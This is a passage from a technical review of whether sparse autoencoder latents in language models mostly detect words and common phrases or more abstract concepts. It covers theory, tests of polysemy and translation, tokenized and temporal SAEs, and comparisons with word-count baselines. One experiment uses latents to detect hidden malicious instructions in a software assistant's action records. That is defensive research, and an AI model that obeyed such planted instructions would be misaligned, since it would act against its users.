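$$\frac{E\big[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\big]}{b^2} = 2\big[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\varphi(u)\big]$$

It gives much lower values than the bound. If the cue is as strong as the varied part ($a = b$), the comparison is:

| Directions of varied content | Upper bound | Exact share kept | Share of the cue kept |
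|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48% | 15% | 56% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.24% | 56% |

For SAEs that keep the $K$ largest entries, the paper gives an upper bound on the share of $\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$. With 100 directions, this bound is about 13 percent for $K = 1$, but it exceeds 100 percent from $K = 8$ upwards and so no longer limits the share.

Ma and colleagues describe their theoretical model as a motivation for their experiments. It assumes that the varied content has no structure. But if many solutions share a step, such as checking the result, that step could have a strong direction of its own, which the SAE would keep despite the penalty. The theorem also doesn't require $v_1$ to correspond to a word. If the language model marked all reasoning with one stable direction, whatever the wording, the theorem would predict that the SAE keeps that direction. The theorem therefore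 predicts word detectors only if the words are more stable than the language model's representation of the concept.

### The same concept in other words

Some latents keep firing when the words change. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent.

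A list of ten n-grams might cover the bridge's name in ten languages, so the feature's responses across languages could still fit the rule claim under a ten n-gram cap. Its responses to photographs are harder to explain this way. The SAE was trained only on activations from text, so it could not have learned to respond to pictures of the bridge as a separate pattern. More likely, the model represents the name and the picture by similar directions.

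A latent for errors in computer code is harder to replace with a list of names. Templeton and colleagues found that it fires on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on misspellings in English prose. It also fires on a division by zero, which contains no misspelled word. They say it may not cover all errors in code and suspect that many other latents cover different kinds.

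One test of an addition latent kept the word and changed its meaning. The latent fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" as adding numbers, but not when "bar" multiplies them. When "bar" only calls another function, the latent fires if that function adds. To predict when the latent fires, a rule would have to follow the definitions through the program, which no list of neighbouring tokens can do in general. Switching the latent on in code without addition made the model behave as if it had to add.

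These examples refute the strong version of the hypothesis for Claude 3 Sonnet, unless the printed tests are misleading. The examples give little evidence about how common such latents are, because Templeton and colleagues selected them by hand from SAEs with millions of latents. They also present the translated sentences only as a basic check.

Later work supports the result on languages only in part. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) treats it as known that some latents are independent of language, and looks for latents that respond to one particular language. It finds many, mostly in middle and late layers. Together they identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. Testing a latent in several languages can therefore show that it responds to only one of them or to the same concept in all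 of them, even in the layers where we would expect the most abstract latents. The evidence from images still comes mainly from the Claude 3 Sonnet examples.

### The same word in other senses

Words with several meanings allow the opposite test, because the analyst can keep the word and change the concept. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* with 1,112 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" can mean the place astronauts go or a gap between teeth. Every test word is a single token in GPT-2 small, so the token alone can't determine the meaning.

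For each sentence, the researchers found the latent with the highest value at the test word. Ideally, this latent should change when, and only when, the word's meaning changes. It did change for "space". They then multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix GPT-2 uses to score next tokens. The top tokens for the latent from the astronaut sentence included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". Those for the latent from the other sentence included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

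Most pairs did not come out this well. For three ready-made SAEs, including one from the GPT-2 collection that Scher used, Minegishi and colleagues report scores that correspond to these shares:

| Model | Different top latent, same meaning | Different top latent, different meanings | Accuracy (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 28% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26% | 30% | 0.52 |

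In GPT-2 small, meaning clearly makes a difference, but 62 percent of the pairs with different meanings still share a top latent. We would expect this if the strongest latent at a token often detects the word itself. In the other two models, the top latent changes about as often when the word's meaning stays the same as when the meaning changes. With 556 pairs of each kind, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance. The top latents in these two models depend on context to some degree, but apparently not on the part that determines the word's meaning.

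Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that larger ones were slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 0.60 with about 6,000 latents to 0.67 with about 49,000, then levelled off. They also conclude that deeper layers separate meanings better, because the top latent differs more often there when the meanings differ. That measure can mislead on its own, since an SAE whose latents fired at random would score almost 100 percent. Accuracy, which also counts the pairs with the same meaning, was no better at layer 6 than at layer 4 for SAEs with 24,576 latents (0.64 against 0.66).

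Comparing only the top latents may also miss the ones that distinguish the meanings. A latent for the word "space" could be the strongest in both sentences, while the second strongest is about astronomy in one and gaps in the other. Minegishi and colleagues suggest comparing all the latent values at the word instead. To test a particular latent, an analyst can collect sentences for each meaning of its supposed trigger word and calculate how often the latent fires on the word in each set. The sentences have to reveal the meaning before the word appears. In "The space between his teeth", the model has processed only "The" when it reaches "space", so even a latent that is sensitive to meaning would lack the context to distinguish the two.

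## Why autoencoders learn word detectors, and which latents are not

In GPT-2 small, the strongest latent at a word often seems to detect the word itself. To test how common such latents are, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model single tokens, each preceded only by the marker that opens every text, and recorded which latents fired. Only the token or its position right after the marker can explain why a latent fires in this setup. They used the same layer-8 SAE as Scher's 2024 experiment, so their results apply to the same latents.

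### What the single-token test counts

The percentages that Dooms and Wilhelm report answer different questions:

| What the latents do | Share as reported | Share of all latents |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on at least one token given alone | 76% | 76% |
| Their top single token matches their firing in longer texts | 39% of the 76% | 30% |
| At least one of their single tokens matches | 66% of the 76% | 50% |
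| Fire on no single token | 24% | 24% |
| Rebuild common unigrams | 35–45% | 35–45% |
| Rebuild common bigrams | Almost 70% | Almost 70% |

The 76 percent can include latents that aren't word detectors. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a latent that fired at random on one in 10,000 inputs would fire on about five tokens and have a 99 percent chance of firing on at least one. A latent for "don't stop" might also be included because it fires weakly on "stop" alone.

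The matches are more informative, because they compare the single tokens with the latent's behaviour in ordinary text. For about half of all latents, at least one token that activates the latent by itself also activates it in longer texts. This share measures neither precision nor recall. For example, a latent that fires on "stop" by itself but on only a fifth of the word's occurrences in running text could still count as a match.

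The last two rows show the estimated share of latents that help the decoder rebuild the activations of common n-grams, whatever else makes those latents fire. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one latent can count in both rows. For example, the activation for "of the" resembles the one for "the", so the same latent can help rebuild both. The paper gives few details about how these two estimates were made, so they are weaker evidence than the single-token results.

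Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 latents of this SAE by hand. Nine respond to one token, such as "Pier", "recipe" or "told". Four respond to a list of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and three to a list of bigrams, such as any token after "sorry" or "apologize". Of the other five, one responds to causal phrases such as "due to" but also seems to depend on information from elsewhere in the text, and two remained unclear. The labels for 16 of the 21 latents fit the rule claim, but nobody checked how often the listed words appear without the latent firing.

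### Why squared error favours common phrases

Dooms and Wilhelm explain the word detectors in three steps, starting with the training data. An SAE trains on activations from every position in a large collection of text, where a few n-grams are extremely common. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found about 2,000 n-grams that can outnumber an arbitrary n-gram by more than a million to one.

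Second, an activation mostly resembles what the model computes from the last few tokens alone. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to closely approximate the activation from the full text in every layer. Another experiment compared the activation at the end of each of about 38,000 prompts, all 128 tokens long, with the activation of every single token given alone. More than 20 percent of the time, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical spelling of it. This held in every layer and model tested, including Gemma 2B, where the right token is one of about 256,000. An SAE can therefore use nearly the same code for "delve" in thousands of different texts.

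The third step is the loss, which averages the squared error over all positions. If context $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the training data, the reconstruction part of the loss is

$$\sum_c p_c\, \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose a word detector would lower the squared error by 1 on a token that fills one position in 200, and another latent would lower it by 10 in a context that fills one position in 100,000. Averaged over all positions, the word detector would lower the error by 0.005 and the other latent by 0.0001. An SAE with room for only one of them would learn the word detector, although the other latent lowers the error ten times as much where it applies.

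Measurements in layers 5, 8 and 11 support this explanation. Reconstruction error is lower for more common tokens, and common n-grams need fewer active latents. The link between frequency and error is weaker for bigrams, possibly because the most common bigrams consist of tokens that the SAE already reconstructs well. The sparsity theorem of Ma and colleagues predicts something similar for the penalty on firing, which favours stable cues. The explanation also fits the random-transformer control, where SAEs produced word detectors from models that had learned nothing.

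Dooms and Wilhelm stress that activations from the last few tokens don't predict the next token as well as the full activations do. The part that depends on the wider context is therefore important for the model's output, even though it accounts for little of the squared error. Using latents to represent that part barely reduces an SAE's reconstruction error, so a shortage of such latents is weak evidence that the model makes little use of context.

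### A lookup table for tokens

If word detectors exist because they reduce the error cheaply, an SAE should learn fewer of them once something else does that job. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore add a lookup table to the decoder, with one learned vector for each token $t$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The encoder stays the same, so the analyst needs the table to reconstruct activations but not to compute latents. Each vector in the table starts as half the activation that its token produces alone, and training then adjusts it. The result is called a Tokenized SAE.

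Fewer than 5 percent of a Tokenized SAE's latents respond to any single token. This isn't directly comparable with the 76 percent above, because the test seems to count only strong firings. But a comparison with an ordinary SAE given the same training supports the result, because the Tokenized SAE's encoder weights are much less similar to single-token activations than the ordinary SAE's are.

Tokenized SAEs also reconstruct activations better. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a Tokenized SAE needs about 25 percent fewer active latents than an ordinary SAE for the same error, and it reaches the ordinary SAE's final error 6 to 10 times faster. At layer 16 of Pythia 1.4B, replacing the real activation with the Tokenized SAE's reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss by 5.5 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for an ordinary SAE. Both Pythia SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens.

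The evidence on quality is thinner. The researchers scored 20 latents from each SAE without knowing which SAE they came from, and rated complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning):

| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's public SAE | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

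If the scores within an SAE have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.4. In that case, the increase from 1.7 to 3.0 is probably real, but the gap between Bloom's SAE and the TopK SAE with a table could be due to chance. Dooms and Wilhelm call these scores preliminary. In their reconstruction comparison, the standard SAE's table stayed at its starting values by mistake.

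Most of the latents that replace the word detectors don't represent abstract concepts. Dooms and Wilhelm sorted about 25 latents from the TopK SAE that has a table, and around 15 respond to parts of words or short n-grams. One fires on "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that", and another on a number followed by a unit such as "feet". Only one follows a theme, the storylines of films. This fits their explanation, because the table removes the reward for memorizing single tokens but not for memorizing common phrases. They suggest extending the table to n-grams.

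The table is also in effect a set of 50,257 perfect word detectors, so the word detectors haven't disappeared. A reader of the forum post asked whether the improvement comes simply from having so many extra vectors. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a Tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents did better than an ordinary one with about 49,000. Counting the table, the two are roughly equal in size. The comparison isn't final, because the ordinary SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was improving slightly faster at the end. About a quarter of its latents had directions similar to vectors in the table.

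The trained table also shows how much word information the activations contain. In layers 5 to 10, Dooms and Wilhelm could identify the current token with 88 to 98 percent accuracy by finding the table vector most similar to the activation. Word detectors therefore represent information that is in the activations, even if SAEs learn so many of them mainly because common words occur so often.

### Latents that no common phrase sets off

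The 24 percent of latents that fire on no single token are the first candidates for detecting something more complex. The later paper and a footnote in the forum post apply this figure only to single tokens, although the post's main text says that these latents respond to no short n-gram. Dooms and Wilhelm separately tested latents on the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. A minority of layer-8 latents responded to none of them and seemed to respond more to meaning. The paper doesn't say how large this minority is.

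A latent can also fail this test without being abstract. It might detect a phrase too rare to be on the list, such as the name of a small town. Dooms and Wilhelm add that a latent may depend on the token's position or on words repeated from earlier in the prompt, which short texts can't show.

Position is also one of the signals Sun and colleagues found in dense latents, which they define as latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Such latents are hard to explain from the passages where they fire most strongly, so other researchers suspected they were side effects of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of equally many ordinary latents did not have this effect,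 so dense latents seem to reflect something in the activations.

Some latents track how far the current token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. To find them, the researchers measured how far each activation points in a latent's direction and correlated this with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. The paragraph latents appear to follow real paragraph breaks, because adding artificial line breaks did not affect them. A list of three-token n-grams can't represent "about 500 tokens from the start". Scher's correlation test also can't find such latents, because it uses texts of exactly 49 tokens, and a latent that depended only on position would have the same mean in every text.

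Another group of latents follows the current subject of the text. These latents fire on long stretches of text and often come in pairs with opposite directions. One pair separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and had a language model judge which of the two subjects the continuation fitted better. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of the continuations unclear when it had examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. If these latents mark whichever subject is current, no fixed list of words could predict where they fire. However, Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent some general property that is hard to describe.

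Other dense latents are closer to words, or have more to do with the model's output:

- In early layers, some fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This grouping predicts their firing with an AUC of about 0.8, so they are related to vocabulary, but a list of all these words would be enormous.
- In the last layer, some raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. They are lexical too, but they concern a word that is not yet in the text.
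- A few have little direct effect on which token the model predicts and instead affect how certain the prediction is. Removing the direction of one of them changed the model's uncertainty far more than removing those of randomly chosen latents.

Dense latents are rare but make up a large share of all firings. In the layer-25 SAE, the 21 dense latents for letters are 20 percent of all dense latents, so there are about 105 in total. Each fires on more than 10 percent of tokens, so more than ten of them fire on an average token. They hardly affect a claim about "most latents", because such a claim counts each latent once, but they are a serious problem for the strong version. Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

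### Scoring each token separately

Common n-grams may be only part of the cause. Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAE's loss, which treats every token as a separate example. The subject of a passage usually stays the same over many tokens, while grammar and word choice change at each one, but an ordinary loss doesn't reward a latent for staying active. Many latents are shallow, such as one for "The" at the start of sentences. This could be because language models don't represent deeper meaning or because SAEs are bad at finding it, and Bhalla and colleagues think the second is more likely.

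Four groups have since changed the input or the loss. Bhalla and colleagues introduced Temporal SAEs, Der and colleagues turn-averaged SAEs, Luo and colleagues persistent SAEs, and Wang and colleagues three kinds of chunk-level SAEs, where a chunk is a run of 32 to 512 tokens:

| Design | What the encoder receives | What the decoder has to rebuild | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | One token's activation | The same activation | A fifth of the latents should have similar values on neighbouring tokens |
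| Persistent | One token's activation | The same activation | The decoder uses a running average of each latent |
| Turn-averaged | The mean activation over one turn of a chat | The same mean | Nothing |
| Mean-Chunk | The mean activation over a chunk | The same mean | Nothing |
| Cross-Chunk | The mean activation over a chunk | The mean over a neighbouring chunk | The model processes the two chunks separately |
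| Joint-Chunk | The mean activation over a chunk | Both means | Only half of the latents predict the neighbour |

### Rewarding smooth latents

In a Temporal SAE, the fifth of the latents that should change slowly also have to rebuild the activation without help from the others. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the values of these latents at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For each text in a training batch, Bhalla and colleagues add the term

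$$-\ln \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a matching term that compares in the opposite direction. The term is small when the latents resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those in other texts. With two texts and similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.37. If the latents had the same values everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69, so latents that never change are no solution.

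To measure smoothness, they take the largest jump of each active latent between neighbouring tokens and divide it by the change in the model's activation. Lower values mean smoother latents. Luo and colleagues later trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same layers of nearly the same models, with partly different results:

| Model | Latents | Bhalla and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
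| Pythia-160M | Meant to be smooth | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | Others | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Meant to be smooth | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Others | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The results agree for Gemma, but the order is reversed for Pythia, so the method may not reliably produce the intended division. In the original study, the Temporal SAE's reconstructions explain 94 percent of the variance in Pythia and 75 percent in Gemma, at most one percentage point less than the alternatives.

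Smoothness alone is weak evidence that latents capture meaning, so Bhalla and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latents at single tokens from exam questions. The classifiers predicted the question's subject, which question the token came from, or the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than other SAEs on the first two tasks and about as well on the third.

When the loss used a random earlier token for its comparison instead of the previous one, accuracy at recognizing the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. The language model was the same in both cases, so the loss partly determines which of the model's information ends up in the latents.

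### Running averages can act as word counts

A persistent SAE has no group of latents that must be smooth. Each latent has its own persistence $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which training sets. If $a_t$ is its value at token $t$, the decoder uses the running average

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, a_t = (1-\lambda) \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k a_{t-k}$$

where $a$ is zero before the text begins. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the effect of a firing halves at every token. With 0.99, it takes about 69 tokens to halve.

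Luo and colleagues found that most latents learn low persistence and a few learn high persistence. In Gemma-2-2B, smoothness is 0.03 for the slowest 1 percent and 0.18 for the fastest half, where lower values mean slower change. Much of this difference arises because a running average changes slowly whatever it averages. The persistence values are better evidence because the loss has no term that favors slowness, so a latent becomes slow only if its earlier firings help reconstruct later activations.

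The averages of the slowest latents also predict a text's subject nearly as well as the averages of latents that the researchers chose using subject labels. But word detectors could do this too. If $a_t$ detects "enzyme", then $h_t$ is a weighted count of "enzyme" in the recent text, and a high count is good evidence that the subject is biology. Luo and colleagues report that adding running averages to an already trained ordinary SAE worked less well, so averaging can't explain the whole result.

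The positions where slow latents fire also count against this explanation. Relative to how common each type of token is, the slowest fifth of latents fire unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions, while the fastest fifth fire more on nouns. A comma is the same token in a biology text and a law text, so if a latent fires on commas in only one of them, the activation at the comma must contain information about earlier words. A token-level test with single words would misclassify this latent as a poor comma detector.

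Slow latents can also preserve information over many tokens. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B processed records of a software assistant's actions, some of which contained a hidden malicious instruction. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the latents at the end of the untrusted text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with ordinary SAEs and fast latents, but stayed higher with slow latents. Here too, a fading count of suspicious words could explain part of the result.

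### Averages over whole passages

Turn-averaged SAEs average the activations across a turn before encoding them, which cancels much of what is specific to single tokens. Der and colleagues trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It reconstructs a turn's mean activation with a normalized error of 0.097, but its error on single tokens is 1.799, worse than always predicting zero. Its latents therefore contain little word-specific information.

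This makes turn-averaged latents worse at identifying a text but better at describing it. In the test of picking the right turn out of ten, they reached 73.9 percent, compared with 95.0 percent for an ordinary SAE with maximum pooling. But when a judge compared two lists of descriptions on how completely they covered the turn's content and style, the turn-averaged list won 87.9 percent of its comparisons. This result may favour turn-averaged latents because the language model that wrote the descriptions received whole turns for them. For ordinary latents, it received texts with the most active tokens marked, which probably leads to descriptions of words.

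In one example, a chatbot states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's latents are about digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged latent is labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". No single word makes the answer incorrect, so a latent that detects the mistake would not be a word detector. The label doesn't show that this latent detects the mistake, because chatbots may get most puzzles of this kind wrong, and then a latent that responds to the type of puzzle would get the same label. Changing 95 to the correct answer, 88, would show whether the latent responds to the mistake.

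Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training every SAE on the same billion tokens and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Their test for concepts is passed by 17.2 percent of latents in the standard SAE and 34.8 percent in the Mean-Chunk SAE, so the share depends heavily on how the SAE was trained.

Cross-Chunk SAEs did best at finding another passage from the same document among many candidates when the two passages had few words in common. The right passage was among the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because a Cross-Chunk SAE trains on nearly the same task. The limit on shared words was 10 percent of all distinct words in the two passages combined, which is less strict than it sounds, because two passages with 100 distinct words each could share 18.

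### More than the current word, or just smoother latents?

An SAE can't add information to the activations it receives, so if a latent reveals the subject of a text, the activations must already contain that information, whatever loss the SAE was trained on. It is harder to tell whether identifying the subject requires more than the identity of each word, and the answer depends on what the encoder receives.

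When activations are averaged over many tokens, word identity alone may be enough to produce latents that look like concepts. In the transformer without layers, the mean activation over a text is a weighted sum of word counts. An SAE trained on such means could learn latents for biology or law, because texts on these subjects use different words. These latents would respond to many different passages, and a judge might well call them concepts, although the model never combined information from two words. The higher share of concepts in Mean-Chunk SAEs and the better descriptions from turn-averaged SAEs therefore don't prove that the model represents more than words.

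Temporal SAEs avoid this problem because their encoder receives one token at a time. If a classifier can identify the subject of an exam question from the latents at a word such as "the", attention must have brought that information from earlier words. Bhalla and colleagues don't report separate results for such words, but they are so common that the classifiers could hardly do well without them. This is good evidence that the model's activations contain more than the current word, though the additional information could be just a collection of earlier words.

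Tests on rewritten text give the best evidence that some latents respond to more than a collection of words. For each of five relations, including planning and backtracking, Wang and colleagues chose one latent per SAE and fixed its threshold in advance. They rewrote passages to remove typical cue words such as "wait" but keep the relation. The Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking still detected 66 percent of the rewritten passages, while the latents from the standard and Temporal SAEs each detected under 5 percent. The Mean-Chunk latents mostly did not activate on passages that kept the cue words but lost the relation.

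Smoothness can't explain this result. The loss of a Mean-Chunk SAE doesn't reward similar values on neighbouring tokens. The Temporal SAE's loss does, but that SAE failed on the rewritten passages. It was the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages, so its latents seem to have relied on the cue words, as Ma and colleagues found with ordinary SAEs.

The latent could still be detecting a longer list of words. A passage about a blocked route may lack "wait" but contain other words typical of backtracking, such as "blocked", "return" and "another". To test this, an analyst could give the model each token of the passage alone, average the activations and train a Mean-Chunk SAE on these averages, which depend only on word counts. If the new SAE's best latent also detected about 66 percent of the rewritten passages, the remaining words would be enough to explain the result. If it detected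 far fewer, the original latent would depend on something the model computes from combinations of words.

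## Can word counts replace latents in practice?

A latent can respond to more than words and still be unnecessary, because many tasks don't depend on what else it responds to. The replacement claim is that n-gram counts do as well as latents on every task. Scher's experiment on abstracts is evidence against this, because latents classified better than counts, but it used one collection of texts and one machine author. Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply latents to political speeches, chatbot answers and search engines. Few compare latents with word counts, and a badly built count table can make latents look better than they are.

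### What makes a comparison fair

Both classifiers should be of the same type and use the same training and test texts, but the analyst should tune each one separately on the training texts, trying the same number of settings for each. Logistic regression usually has a penalty that keeps its weights small, and the best penalty for 24,576 latents is probably not the best one for 104,830 n-grams.

The n-grams must also come from the training texts. If an analyst picks and weights the best eight of 104,830 n-grams on the 2,000 held-out texts, chance alone can produce an AUC of about 0.65. Choosing latents on the held-out texts would inflate their score in the same way.

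The right number of inputs depends on the question. Comparing eight latents with eight n-grams shows which set holds more information, and this favours latents that each cover many phrases. The claim that n-gram counts can replace latents doesn't limit the number of n-grams, so only a comparison with a large count table can refute it. Reporting accuracy for 8, 64, 512 and all columns answers both questions.

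A second dataset with different vocabulary is the hardest test for word counts. A classifier trained on computer-science abstracts may put a large weight on "this paper", which is useless in medical abstracts that say "this study". Latent 3657 in GPT-2 small often fires on the noun in both phrases, so a weight on that latent could still be useful in the medical abstracts. If accuracy on the new texts falls from 91 to 70 percent with counts but only from 94 to 88 percent with latents, the latents capture something that the words of the first dataset don't. If both lose about 20 points, the latents probably relied on the same words.

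Two simple checks can reveal an unfair baseline. First, the analyst can give the count classifier an easy label, such as whether a text contains a semicolon. If the classifier fails, the count table has no column for semicolons. Second, the analyst can train both classifiers on a quarter, half and all of the texts. If the count classifier is still improving at the end and the latent classifier is not, part of the gap comes from a shortage of training texts. The latents have an advantage here because the language model and the SAE learned from far more text than the count classifier did.

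Columns missing from a table of word counts matter especially when the task is to detect machine-written text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study of sparse probing, which means training classifiers on a few latents. One latent predicted whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. A default word counter drops punctuation, so it would do worse than this latent, but a count of full stops might do as well. In the task of Kuznetsov and colleagues, two of the useful latents depended on sentence length, so a fair table would also need a column for the number of words per sentence.

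Testing whether word counts can replace latents requires a baseline built from word counts. Critics of SAEs often point out that latents do worse than linear probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's raw activations. Because latents and probes both get their inputs from the language model, that comparison doesn't show how well word counts would do.

### Three hundred phrases against 33 concepts

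*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) comes closer to a direct test. Its method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which headline gets more clicks. An embedding model turns each text into one vector of 1,536 numbers, and an SAE with roughly a thousand latents trains on these vectors. Each latent therefore has only one value per text, so we can't compare it with words token by token.

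A lasso regression then picks the latents that best predict the outcome. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads texts with high and low values of each chosen latent and describes the difference. Finally, a smaller model marks which held-out texts contain the described concept, and a regression on these marks predicts the outcome. The scores therefore measure how well the smaller model's marks predict the outcome, not how well the latents do.

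One of the datasets contains US congressional speeches from 2005 to 2007, cut into excerpts of up to ten sentences, and the task is to predict the speaker's party. An earlier study had published 300 phrases of two or three words, 150 typical of each party. Counts of these phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 concepts from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant in a regression that included the phrase counts. In a separate run, 20 concepts alone reached 0.70.

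The phrase list is a weak baseline, however. It has no single words, and the regression could not choose other phrases from the 114,000 training excerpts. Many excerpts probably contain none of the 300 phrases, which limits the AUC however partisan the phrases are. If a share $q$ of each party's excerpts contains no listed phrase, the classifier has to guess whenever it compares two such excerpts, so

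$$\text{AUC} \le 1 - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

With $q = 0.8$, even perfect phrases would reach only 0.68. The result shows that this published list misses a lot, but that may not be true of word counts in general.

Some of the concepts are themselves n-grams. The one that most strongly indicates a Republican speaker is "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'", which a text search could find without an SAE or a language model. In restaurant reviews, a concept about enthusiastic exclamation marks predicts high ratings. Other concepts add information that a phrase lacks. The published list links "oil companies" to Democrats, but the phrase doesn't show whether speakers praise or criticize them. The matching concept from HypotheSAEs is criticism of oil companies.

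Movva and colleagues also tried their method without the SAE, letting the lasso choose directly from the embedding's 1,536 dimensions. Prediction was nearly as good, with an average score of 0.706 over the three real datasets, compared with 0.717 with the SAE. But only 30 of 60 concepts were significant, compared with 45 of 60 with the SAE. The SAE's main benefit was to give people more distinct concepts to read. To test whether n-grams could do the same, one could have the same lasso choose 20 n-grams from the training texts and the same language model describe what they share. None of the main comparisons includes this test.

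### How accurate a rule has to be

HypotheSAEs rests on an inequality that also helps to connect the rule claim with the replacement claim. Let $Z$ be 1 if a latent fires in a text and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text contains the described concept. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, the separation is

$$S(Z) = \big|E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\big|$$

If 60 percent of the texts where a latent fires are by Republicans, against 45 percent of the others, its separation is 0.15. Movva and colleagues prove that

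$$\big|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)\big| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\hat{Z}=0),\, P(Z=0)\big)}$$

where precision and recall count texts instead of tokens. The inequality involves only yes-or-no variables, so it should apply equally if $\hat{Z}$ records whether a text matches an n-gram rule.

If a rule has a precision and recall of 0.9, and the latent and the rule each occur in 10 percent of texts, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A latent with a separation of 0.30 could then lose at most a little over a third of that separation when the rule replaces it. But the significant concepts that predict clicks on headlines have separations of only 0.09 to 0.26, and a latent at the lower end could lose all of its separation if the rule made its errors on the wrong texts. Good n-gram rules for every latent would therefore not guarantee that counts do as well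 as the latents on a task. The worst case may be rare, but only a test on the task can rule it out.

### A toolkit that rarely meets a word counter

Jiang and colleagues use latents to compare large text datasets, look for concepts that occur together, group texts and search for texts with a given property. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, apply an SAE with 65,536 latents to the activation at every token, and keep each latent's maximum over the text.

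To compare datasets, Jiang and colleagues look for latents that fire in a larger share of texts in one than in another. Their baselines are language models that read the texts and propose differences. The SAE method used two to eight times fewer tokens and found larger differences on average. Jiang and colleagues don't include a word-count baseline, although counting words would take even less compute. They say that term statistics may miss context, but they don't test this in the comparison.

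Simple counts could have found several of the differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened its answers with phrases such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!" about 51 percentage points more often than other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used tables drawn with vertical bars 38 points more often, which a count of that character would reveal. A less obvious difference is that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often. Given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends by asking about a basket, it pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket earlier. Word counts would detect polite phrases such as "let me know", but not that the question was ambiguous.

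Word counts might also replace latents for grouping texts. Ordinary embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money or time. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the latents related to step-by-step reasoning, the groups reflected how the solutions were written. One group's description mentions transition words like "First" and "Then", and another's mentions connectors like "so" and "since". A count table with columns for these four words might produce similar groups. Many analysts remove such common words before counting, and this baseline would then fail only because the words were missing.

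In another case, latents for mathematics and lists in users' prompts often occurred together with a latent for "hope" in the answers in the training data for Tulu-3, an open language model. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tulu-3 had learned to write, sometimes even in answers to coding questions. Counting five-word phrases in the answers would probably have found it. Linking it to mathematical prompts would have been harder, because no single word identifies them all.

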